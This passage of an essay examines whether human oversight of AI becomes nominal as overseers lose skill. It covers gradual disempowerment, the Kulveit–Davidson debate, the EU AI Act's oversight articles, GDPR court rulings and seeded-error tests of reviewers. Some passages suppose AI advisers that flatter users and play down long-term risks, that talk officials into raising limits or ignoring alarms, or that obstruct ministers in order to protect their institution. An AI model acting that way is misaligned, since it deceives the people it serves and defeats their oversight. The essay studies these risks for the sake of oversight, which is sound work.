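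Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply first that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Their second reply is that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is persuasive. Their evidence of lasting harm is weaker, because it includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and neither shows that professionals lose their judgement over several years.

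The World Economic Forum article emphasizes speed more. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%. The best AI system scored 39% when researchers released the test in 2023 and about 94% in 2026. According to the article, better AI can weaken oversight because overseers hand over more of the work and have less first-hand command of what remains. But the test scores show AI overtaking experts whose skill may not have declined. This gap, evaluation asymmetry, would grow even if every expert practised daily. The article recommends regular work without AI, which would slow the loss of skill but not help experts understand work that was always beyond them.

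The article counts oversight as real only if the overseer could still do the job without the AI system. Otherwise, "oversight stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature". This standard is so demanding that most finance ministers would have failed it long before AI. The article is more convincing about the institutions around ministers. It says that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates, and calls for more people who understand AI models and can explain them to legislators.

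### States that no longer depend on their citizens

So far, a government that approves bad policy without understanding it can expect trouble from the people it depends on. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, states need workers to tax, soldiers to defend them and clerks to run their offices. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. Depending on people gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

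AI systems could remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, governments will collect more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to invest in people. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for police and soldiers who can refuse orders, and make protests easier to prevent. AI systems might also draft laws, interpret them and eventually decide cases. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens. Norway shows that oil revenue need not have this effect in an established democracy, though it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour.

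Governments would have strong reasons to replace human administrators with AI systems anyway. A state that insisted on human administrators might fall behind its rivals, and AI systems can work continuously at low cost. If a government can control them, they also don't take bribes or build a power base of their own.

In the milder version of this future, elections continue and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Their sovereignty is nominal, like that of a constitutional monarch who signs bills that others wrote. Oversight boards may survive but have little control over the systems that implement policy, and anyone who wants to review a decision may need another AI system to do it. In the worst version, people cannot understand the law without AI assistance, and governments treat human decision-makers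 as a source of delay and error and remove them.

This adds the loss of outside correction to Bainbridge's argument. If the minister's rule bankrupts a region today, the region's voters, taxpayers and civil servants can make the government change the rule, even if the minister didn't understand the formula. They don't need to understand the algebra to know that their hospital has closed. If the state no longer needs their taxes or labour, it has less reason to respond to their anger, and a mistake that nobody in the ministry can recognise may also go uncorrected from outside.

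The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, including in government, and relies mainly on historical analogies for what would follow. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how long a similar process would take. Sahoo argues that institutions which devote all their resources to visible crises lose their experts, and that below some threshold they no longer have the resources to rebuild. In the paper's simulation, this takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with the usual ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not much use as forecasts.

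### The argument in steps

Put together, the case that control becomes nominal runs roughly as follows.

1. People acquire and keep the ability to judge a kind of work mainly by doing it, or by practising it with feedback.
2. As AI systems improve, organisations hand over the work and don't provide enough practice to replace it.
3. Overseers therefore lose the ability to judge the work, and their successors never acquire it.
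4. Overseers have no other good way to tell sound proposals from bad ones, such as results, independent tests or rival advisers. **(Weakest premise)**
5. An overseer who cannot tell them apart has to approve everything or refuse everything, and refusing becomes too costly once nobody can do the work by hand.
6. Rebuilding the skill takes longer than a crisis allows, and citizens lose the leverage to insist on it.
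7. Overseers therefore keep formal control, while real authority passes to the systems that prepare the proposals.

The weakest claim is that overseers have no other way to judge. Bainbridge's evidence is mostly about taking over a process, and judging a proposal may require much less skill. A minister who could never draft a formula can still see that a region has run out of money, or pay a second team to look for flaws. Those who think authority works without understanding add that trustworthy AI advisers could do the checking. The usual replies are that results may arrive years too late, and that a minister who cannot assess the first AI system will have the same difficulty with the second. Both replies have some merit, but neither shows that every substitute will fail.

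### Why aviation became safer

Aviation is an awkward case for this view because flying became safer as pilots handed more of it to computers. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) reports that the newest generation of aircraft, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits, had about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years, roughly a third of the previous generation's rate. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of accidents in which pilots lose control in flight is 90% lower in the newer aircraft.

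Airbus sells these aircraft, and some of the difference may be due to which airlines fly them. In 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Still, it is hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

Defenders of the view can accept all of this, because accident rates measure how well pilots and computers perform together. Pilots could become worse at flying by hand while passengers became safer. An autopilot also does not set the destination, so a pilot who relies on it gives up less control than a minister who lets an AI system decide which regions get money.

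Pilots also have to practise. Gan and Gan note that a US airline pilot may not fly passengers without having made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. American reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. Finance ministers have no similar requirement. Even in aviation, though, pilots' practice is patchy. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

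Crashes are also hard to miss, and states have a duty to investigate them. According to IATA, governments completed only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with international rules, but the accidents themselves were known. A grant formula that gradually underfunds one region may never produce an event that anyone investigates.

The last difference is that a trained person can still fly an airliner. An airline whose pilots have lost skill can retrain them in a simulator with an instructor who knows how to land. If the budget rule depends on relationships that no economist has understood, the ministry has nobody who could teach its staff, and more practice at the old way of writing budgets would not produce such a person.

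## The view that authority works without understanding

On this view, people can have authority over work they couldn't do themselves, as nearly everyone in charge of a large organisation does. A patient with a worn-out knee can't perform the operation and may not know which implant is best, but can decide whether to have surgery, ask another surgeon for a second opinion, notice afterwards whether stairs have become easier, and go elsewhere next time. Shareholders direct companies they couldn't run, clients instruct lawyers whose arguments they couldn't write, and health ministers oversee health systems though few of them could treat a patient.

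People who hold this view think the finance minister's position is normal. The minister may not be able to understand the budget rule, but can set its aims, judge its results, compare advisers and dismiss them. The main reply to the argument that control becomes nominal once overseers lose their skill is that people in authority have always relied on these methods.

### What a client needs to know

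Some ways of directing a specialist take much more technical understanding than others.

| What the principal does | What the principal has to know | Technical understanding needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the aims | What they want and what they would give up for it | Little, if someone describes the options honestly |
| Judges the results | Whether things are better than they would have been | Almost none if the result is plain, a lot if it comes late or has many causes |
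| Compares advisers | Whether they agree, and how their past advice turned out | Little to notice a disagreement, more to settle it |
| Dismisses the specialist | Whether someone acceptable can take over | None to dismiss, but the replacement needs it |
| Checks the work | Whether each step is right | Nearly as much as the specialist has |

The minister needs to follow the algebra only to check the work. But the patient's ignorance does little harm partly because other people understand surgery. Colleagues watch the surgeon, a second surgeon can read the same scan, and a licensing body can investigate complaints. A minister who relies on an AI system also needs someone to watch it, review its work and investigate complaints.

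A shareholder can sell within minutes without having read the accounts, though the price depends on buyers who have read them. Shareholders also elect a board to watch the managers for them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites Cullen and Brennan, who distinguish control, monitoring and oversight and show that boards can't achieve all three. Many companies serve their shareholders well anyway, so partial control can be enough.

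Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that administrative law governs agencies that have more expertise than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that may drift from their original goals. It sets rules for when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate and which procedures keep the agency to its task. Caputo thinks these rules offer lessons for delegating to AI systems, but warns that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether those decisions serve the user's interests.

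### Choosing ends and leaving the means to experts

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) argues that people can govern without expertise. He is responding to the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that voters have little reason to do the hard work of informing themselves because one vote hardly affects an election. Christiano agrees that most people lack the time to master policy, but denies that they lose control as a result. In his view, citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, meaning the things they value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. Politicians then negotiate over those aims, while officials and experts work out the means.

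Christiano gives two main reasons for dividing the work this way. In everyday life, people learn about their own values and interests but little about econometrics. The choice of aims also reflects the interests of particular groups more than a scientific theory does, so people have a stronger claim to an equal say in that choice.

Experts might still pursue their own aims, and politicians might ignore the best available knowledge. Christiano describes four mechanisms that can prevent this. All were meant for human experts, but each has a possible counterpart for AI advisers.

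| Mechanism | How it works among people | A possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | Members of a party share aims, so they can trust advice they can't fully check | Alignment that someone has tested |
| Overlapping understanding | An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to voters | People who still understand part of the work |
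| Competition | Rival parties have a reason to expose each other's bad economics | Systems from different suppliers |
| Sanctions | Experts lose their reputation, politicians lose office | The supplier loses the contract |

When these mechanisms work, experts filter out the theories they find indefensible. A politician can then act on any theory with substantial expert support, even without knowing why it is better than its rivals. Christiano accepts that the choice among the surviving theories may be arbitrary, but the process still responds to evidence because the experts have already excluded the worst options. On this account, the minister could sign a budget rule without being able to defend it and still take part in a process that usually produces reasonable rules.

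Christiano claims only that a democracy can work like this, and calls the evidence incomplete. The filter is unreliable if the experts don't care about the politician's aims or have little incentive to do good work. If one group pays for all the expertise, the advice may reflect that group's interests. AI could create a similar problem if the economist, the policy analyst and the journalist all rely on the same system, because they may then be unable to correct one another.

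Ends and means are also hard to separate. The budget formula's weight on unemployment determines how much richer regions give up for poorer ones. By Christiano's definition, that is a choice about aims and belongs to elected politicians. But the weight looks like a technical setting, and the minister may not recognise it as a choice unless an adviser points it out.

AI advisers can also have built-in priorities. *Behavioural feasible set* compared a language model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The original model tended to put shareholders first, while the trained one favoured customers and employees. A company that used either model without measuring these priorities would not know which ones it had adopted.

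Even an adviser that shares the minister's aims has to know how literally to take instructions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts a delegate, which follows people's instructions or imitates their past choices, with a trustee, which does what it judges to be in their interest, sometimes against their short-term preferences. If the minister asks for a popular budget, a delegate drafts one, but a trustee might draft a less popular one that avoids a crisis in five years. The trustee may serve the minister better, but it has also decided for the minister how much the future matters.

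### Davidson's case for relying on AI advisers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson (2025) responds to Kulveit and colleagues' worry that politicians will keep power in name only while AI systems tell them which laws to pass. Davidson thinks this would be good if the AI were well aligned. The essay is a set of rough notes, but it argues for delegation to AI unusually directly.

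Its main argument is that people with formal power would see a loss of power coming and stop it. Suppose a president or the head of an AI company has an AI adviser that is truthful and more capable than any human. The adviser would warn them if their current course led to disaster, and they would want to hear the warning. They would still have the legal authority to change course. Davidson adds that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so the people in charge could negotiate with one another. Because they would deal with each other repeatedly, each side would have a reason to keep its promises. AI could also help them reach agreements.

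This argument applies to people who already hold power. Davidson accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour they no longer need, and that a small group could end up with nearly all the power. But Davidson calls this a concentration of power among humans, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The finance minister may therefore keep control of the budget while the regions lose their influence over the minister.

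Davidson's remedy for many of the problems with oversight is to give everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a similar idea for local government, whose proceedings affect many people who don't have time to attend. It also predicts that law will play a key part in keeping such systems aligned with the people they represent.

Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand over decisions to AI "could be a grave mistake". People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might be better motivated as well as more capable. Having humans make the decisions could then be like letting a ten-year-old make them. If control means getting the outcomes one wants, people might gain control by delegating, just as a patient has more control over their knee if they hire a surgeon than if they operate on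 it themselves.

An aligned AI might be easier to direct than a human official. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that officials follow their instructions partly because of rewards and punishments, whereas training can make an AI system's objectives its own. Overseers would then have less need to guard against disobedience, but they would still have to ask whether the system had the right objectives and was achieving them.

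Many people seem reluctant to delegate even to an AI that shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants tended to prefer advice from AI systems with values like their own. When they considered the same advisers for tasks with more autonomy, this preference weakened and more of them opted out altogether. If Davidson is right, some of this caution could do harm. But people who can't tell whether an adviser is aligned have good reason to be more careful about letting it act than about hearing its advice.

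Davidson also argues that slow problems leave time to respond. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late, and powerful opponents would resist any attempt to stop it. A gradual loss of influence would be easier to study as it happened, and the incentive to fix it would grow as more people lost out. AI could help solve it too. Davidson concludes that much of the work on this problem can wait.

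This argument is more convincing for some measures than for others. A parliament can pass a law on AI advisers once it sees how they behave, but it can't quickly replace economists who retired ten years earlier. A slow decline may also never produce a moment when action seems urgent. The minister would then depend on the AI adviser to warn of the problem, so the extra time is much less useful if the adviser isn't truthful.

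### Why truthful advisers might not be available

Davidson makes the strongest case for the other side by imagining a market with about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of companies that adapt and sell their systems. Customers like being flattered, so sellers invest less in truthfulness. The systems remain accurate where people can check them but play down long-term risks. Developers stop offering honest answers on topics that make them look bad, and states want systems that justify their own policies. The companies don't want to admit any of this internally, so eventually even their owners and employees have no truthful adviser. A minority may still want the truth, but others take their warnings as political attacks.

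In this scenario the people in charge are also too numerous and divided to coordinate easily. Suppose two countries want their AI systems to guarantee a treaty. One country's system would have to inspect the other system's code and training data to check that it would keep its commitments. The second country refuses because nobody has verified the inspecting system either, and it might leak the country's secrets.

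Davidson found this case more convincing than expected but still thinks the outcome is unlikely. AI systems have to be truthful where people can check them, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. AI company employees would have strong reasons to want a truthful system and could run one internally. Davidson also doubts that customers dislike the truth enough to suppress every warning.

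The minister needs honesty most where nobody can check the answer. An adviser might report last year's spending accurately and still give an overly optimistic forecast for the next decade, and its record on spending would make the forecast more persuasive. It therefore matters a great deal whether honesty carries over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, which Davidson offers as a possibility rather than a finding.

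### To whom a government's AI would be aligned

Even a perfectly truthful and obedient AI system has to obey someone, and in a comment on Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit asks whom a government's systems would serve. If they serve the US government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose, leaving no human with real power. If they serve the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Kulveit thinks leaders are often closer to servants of their institutions than to masters of them, and gives the example of the British king, in whose name much is done that he doesn't decide.

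Davidson replies that the people in office would foresee this and change the systems' goals. Davidson also asks why systems that did serve the state wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's worry seems stronger for goals that a state never wrote down. A finance ministry's AI might protect the ministry's budget and reputation because the ministry's records show officials doing so for decades. Each minister would usually find the AI helpful, but it would obstruct any who proposed shrinking the ministry.

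A third option is to align the system with the office. The system would follow the current minister's lawful instructions, refuse unlawful ones and serve the next minister after an election. Many countries expect roughly this of civil servants, and it avoids both of Kulveit's bad outcomes. But somebody has to decide what the office requires when the minister and parliament disagree. If the AI system decides, it gains some of the power that the arrangement was supposed to leave with people.

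Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit believes people could lose power even if AI systems did what their developers wanted and resolved conflicts between those wishes tolerably well, but accepts that the danger depends on misalignment if alignment means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks alignment in the first, weaker sense would already remove much of the danger, at least compared with AI systems that seek power.

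Personal AI representatives raise a related problem. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit points out that companies and states would have them too. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers but might still outwit them, because they are human. With AI, the person's cheap assistant could face a system with far more computing power. The company's systems could also share information and plans easily, while millions of personal assistants would serve people with conflicting aims. Kulveit expects representatives to help somewhat, but thinks people also need a state that aims to empower them.

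### Control without matching the system's ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar confidence in human control without relying on aligned advisers. They reject the idea that humans must either trust an AI system completely or approve its every action. If people review everything, they lose most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or the organisation loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from fields such as engineering and computer security, several of which would suit the budget system:

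- A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set limit. Payments could halt if any region's grant fell by more than 10% in a year.
- A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, such as last year's grants.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs. The budget system could draft rules but have no access to the payment accounts.
- Reversible actions let people undo mistakes. The ministry could pay in monthly instalments and correct an error before the next one.

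None of these requires the minister to understand the formula. Someone has to know that a 10% cut would be harmful, but regional officials can explain that without algebra. The limits also have to cover the right things. A circuit breaker on annual cuts won't stop a rule that takes 2% from the same region every year, which would cost it about 18% over ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't become much more capable than people who use AI. They expect AI to have little advantage over trained humans in forecasting political events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems now score far above human experts on GPQA. Those experts worked without AI, so the result doesn't refute the prediction, but people who can't judge an AI system's answers may add little to its performance. If AI could also talk officials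 into raising a limit or ignoring an alarm, simple controls would protect much less.

### When authority without understanding works

The view is most plausible under four conditions, all of which usually hold for patients and shareholders. The first is that someone has checked that the adviser's priorities match the principal's. A ministry can't tell this from the quality of the drafts it receives. *Behavioural feasible set* recommends testing a system's priorities in each area of use before buying it, and again after every update, because updates can change them. The minister doesn't have to design the tests but does need someone trustworthy who can.

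Results also have to be visible. Christiano borrows a distinction from the philosopher Alvin Goldman between esoteric statements, such as "the forecast of tax revenue is biased", which outsiders can hardly verify, and exoteric ones, such as "the hospital has closed", which they can. Judging by results works when the exoteric facts become known in time. A budget rule that fails only in a recession may look sound for seven years, by which time the minister has left. If the same AI system also compiles the regional statistics, the minister is using its reports to judge its work. An independent statistics office and visits to the regions would help.

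The third condition is access to rival advisers that don't share the same flaw. Suppose each of three AI advisers misses one serious error in ten. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error only once in 1,000. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a shared weakness, such as the same faulty data, all three will miss about 50 in 1,000, and adding more advisers of the same kind will barely help. Mansbridge and colleagues describe a similar failure in politics in the opening chapter of the book that contains Christiano's essay. One institution can often make up for another's mistakes, but not when they are so closely tied that they all think alike. The minister therefore gains more from adding one adviser with different data and methods than from adding several near-copies of an existing one.

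Finally, the principal needs to be able to leave the arrangement. A patient can leave a surgeon because other surgeons exist, and the minister needs a fallback rule in case the new one fails, data that another supplier can use, and people able to run the replacement. Competition may make these hard to keep. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the idea that people will control AI systems simply because they own them. He argues that owners who let their systems act freely will beat those who stay in charge, and that overseers who slow things down may lose their jobs. This pressure is stronger on a trading firm than on a finance ministry, which has no rival that can take over its work next month. A ministry can therefore keep the option of leaving, and can test it by running one region's grants without the AI system for a few months.

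## The view that law and training can keep overseers competent

States require people to prove their competence for some kinds of dangerous work. Surgeons have to pass examinations, and airline pilots have to keep practising landings. On this view, states can regulate the oversight of AI systems in the same way. Legislators can require competent overseers, regulators can test them, and the organisations that save money by using AI can pay for the training. Such rules would work against the incentive in Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal has less reason to stay informed as the agent improves.

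So far, legislators have made more progress with the requirement than with the test.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk AI system between the provider, which supplies it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so it covers the benefits officer's system. The list doesn't include drafting budget rules, so the Act's oversight rules would not apply to the finance minister.

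According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers have to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
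- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 covers both the competence to understand and interpret a system and the formal control needed to override or stop it. But it is mainly a rule about design, so a provider can comply by building a system that a suitable person could oversee, even if the welfare office employs no such person.

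The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies their competence. A manager could argue that a half-day course is enough for the benefits officer, and the wording of Article 26 doesn't settle whether it is.

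Article 14 itself requires competent people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a photograph. At least two of them must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

The clause on automation bias requires little, because an officer can know about the tendency and still give in to it when signing the twenty-seventh file. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review which found that automation bias affects experts too, and that training or instructions had not prevented it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and so doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. For example, the provider of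 the welfare system can add a warning to the screen, but only the welfare office can reduce the officer's workload of forty files.

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office that installs its system early in 2027 might therefore use it for more than three years before the Act requires competent overseers, and its officers may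 not have assessed a claim by hand in that time.

The amending law also weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy among staff generally. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the law's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular. That concern is reasonable for a small business that uses a chatbot to answer emails. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent. This is now the main competence requirement that applies to them, but it doesn't specify how to measure competence.

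### How courts recognise token review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

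The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. If the benefits officer really decides each claim, the article doesn't apply, so a claimant who wants its protection has to argue that the officer's signature is a formality. Organisations can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk classification in the same way. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

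Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines go further than the wording of Article 22 by treating competence as part of what makes a decision human.

Courts have since had to apply the distinction. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose low score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no effective protection, since the lender made the decision but only SCHUFA knew how the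 score was calculated.

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said that employees in its risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. In a parallel ruling the same day, it also applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the automated assignment of rides and calculation of fares, so drivers could demand an explanation of how these worked.

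In both cases the judges looked beyond who was formally responsible for the decision. In SCHUFA they asked how much the score influenced the outcome, and in Uber they asked what the reviewers had actually done. Neither question quite tests competence. A lender with excellent analysts might rely heavily on a score because it is accurate, and an incompetent reviewer could spend an hour on a file, speak to the driver and still reach the wrong conclusion. The rulings can help expose reviewers who don't examine cases, but a court would need other evidence to identify a reviewer who makes the effort but lacks the competence to judge them.

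### Newer laws outside the EU

Britain put the distinction into law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision, which is close to the question in the SCHUFA case. The government can add detail through regulations.

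South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to arrange human management and supervision of high-impact AI. Vietnam's AI Law, which took effect in March 2026, makes human control and the ability to intervene a general principle. A Malaysian proposal would give people a right to have an automated decision reviewed by a competent person. This would let the people affected by a decision insist on competence, and a claimant who has lost a benefit is more likely to question a reviewer's qualifications than the office that appointed the reviewer is.

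The wording of these laws differs, but regulators everywhere have to turn words such as "meaningful", "supervision" and "competent" into something they can check.

### What effective oversight depends on

A 2025 EDPS paper on oversight, the source of several of the earlier cases, uses them to challenge twelve common assumptions. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a person when it meets an unusual case. The system may be unable to recognise that the case is unusual. Others concern the overseer. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country received scores from a tool that predicts severe violence between partners, but they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores and sometimes followed the recommendations uncritically.

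The EDPS also rejects the idea that human oversight can make up for a bad system. IBM relied on doctors to catch the mistakes of Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. A law that requires competent overseers could therefore do harm if regulators treated that requirement as a reason to approve a system that performs poorly.

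The EDPS adapts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, replacing self-control with the freedom to override the system. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight more finely, into three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening. To monitor, overseers need the right information to be available, and they have to detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they have to be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and an effective intervention has to be feasible at that moment.

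The finer division is more useful for testing because an organisation can fail each condition separately. Suppose an auditor changes one number in a disability claim so that the AI system wrongly recommends refusing it. The error can get past the officer at five points.

| Condition | How the welfare office could fail |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The medical letter that would reveal the error doesn't appear on the officer's screen |
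| The overseer detects it | The officer has the letter but doesn't notice the discrepancy |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The officer notices the discrepancy but thinks it makes no difference to the award |
| The overseer is capable of acting | The officer knows the refusal is wrong but signs it to meet a target |
| Intervention is feasible | The officer corrects the award, but the software has already sent the refusal |

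Training would help mainly with detection and interpretation. EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and teach operators how to respond to the most common ones. It cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. This is compatible with the review that Gan and Gan cite, if people learn more from being misled by a system than from being warned about it. But trainers can only include failures they already know about.

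Gaube and colleagues also define effectiveness by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Overseers might achieve this by taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or, most ambitiously, combining their judgement with the AI's to do better than either would alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects before it writes a test. An officer who can take over the whole caseload during a breakdown may be poor at finding one wrong file in forty, and the reverse is also possible.

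### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of enforcing Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but an office could pass even if its officers never caught an error. The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly.

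Proposals for technical checks have a similar weakness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests confirming that a human operator can take control at any time during operation. An inspector can confirm this in a minute by pressing the button, but that doesn't test whether the operator would know when to take control.

Langer and colleagues don't think testing can simply replace checklists. Testing requires people trained in experimental methods, results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat a test after it updates the system or changes its staff. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer, especially when they involve fairness. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test when the results are unclear. This seems too lenient for assessing competence, because a checklist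 can give clear results about training records without providing any evidence of skill.

Airport security shows that routine testing is practical. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into screeners' X-ray images. The pictures appear at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one. This keeps them alert and measures their performance. The EDPS calls for standard measures of human oversight but doesn't propose a pass mark.

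### A seeded-error test with a pass mark

A welfare office could run a similar test. An auditor plants two errors a day among the benefits officer's forty files and removes any the officer misses before a claimant receives the wrong letter. After 25 working days, the officer has seen 50 planted errors and caught 35.

The detection rate in the test is 70%, but luck affects the result. The officer's true detection rate is the share they would catch over a very large number of similar errors. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin of error is roughly

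1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.127

or about 13 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, a more accurate formula for small samples, gives a plausible range of 56% to 81%. The officer might therefore miss fewer than one error in five, or more than two in five.

If a regulator wants officers to catch at least 70% of errors, a pass mark of 41 out of 50 would give better evidence that an officer meets the standard than a pass mark of 35, which is exactly 70%.

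| Officer's true detection rate | Chance of passing with a pass mark of 35 | Chance of passing with a pass mark of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 57% | 4% |
| 80% | 97% | 44% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 98% |

The lower mark would pass one in ten of the officers who catch only 60% of errors, while the higher mark would fail more than half of those who catch 80%, which is well above the standard. The regulator has to decide which mistake is worse. For disability claims, I expect most regulators would start near the lower mark and retest people who only just pass, since an office that suspended half its good officers would soon have too few reviewers.

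A longer test would reduce both mistakes. If an officer caught 350 of 500 planted errors, the plausible range would narrow to about 66% to 74%, but at two errors a day the test would take a year. Ten officers could reach a combined 500 in five weeks. The regulator could then estimate how well the office performs as a whole, but it could miss a few officers who catch almost nothing if excellent colleagues raise the combined result.

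The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because an officer who rejected every file would catch all 50 errors. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, raising the false-alarm rate allowed to reviewers from 5% to 20% raises their detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% when the automated checker fails, without any increase in skill. The earlier arithmetic for a veto gives a suitable limit for the welfare office. If the AI system gets 2% of its decisions wrong and the officer catches 70% of the errors, review starts to do net harm when the officer overturns more than about 1.4% of sound decisions, or about 13 of the 950 files without planted errors. The auditor can count the sound decisions overturned by rechecking only the files the officer overturned.

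The choice of errors can matter more than the pass mark. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses videos of teaching, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's score was wrong by two points and 55% when it was wrong by four. A welfare office that planted only obvious errors could therefore pass without improving its officers. An outside auditor should choose the errors, preferably based on mistakes the system has made before, and keep their number and timing secret.

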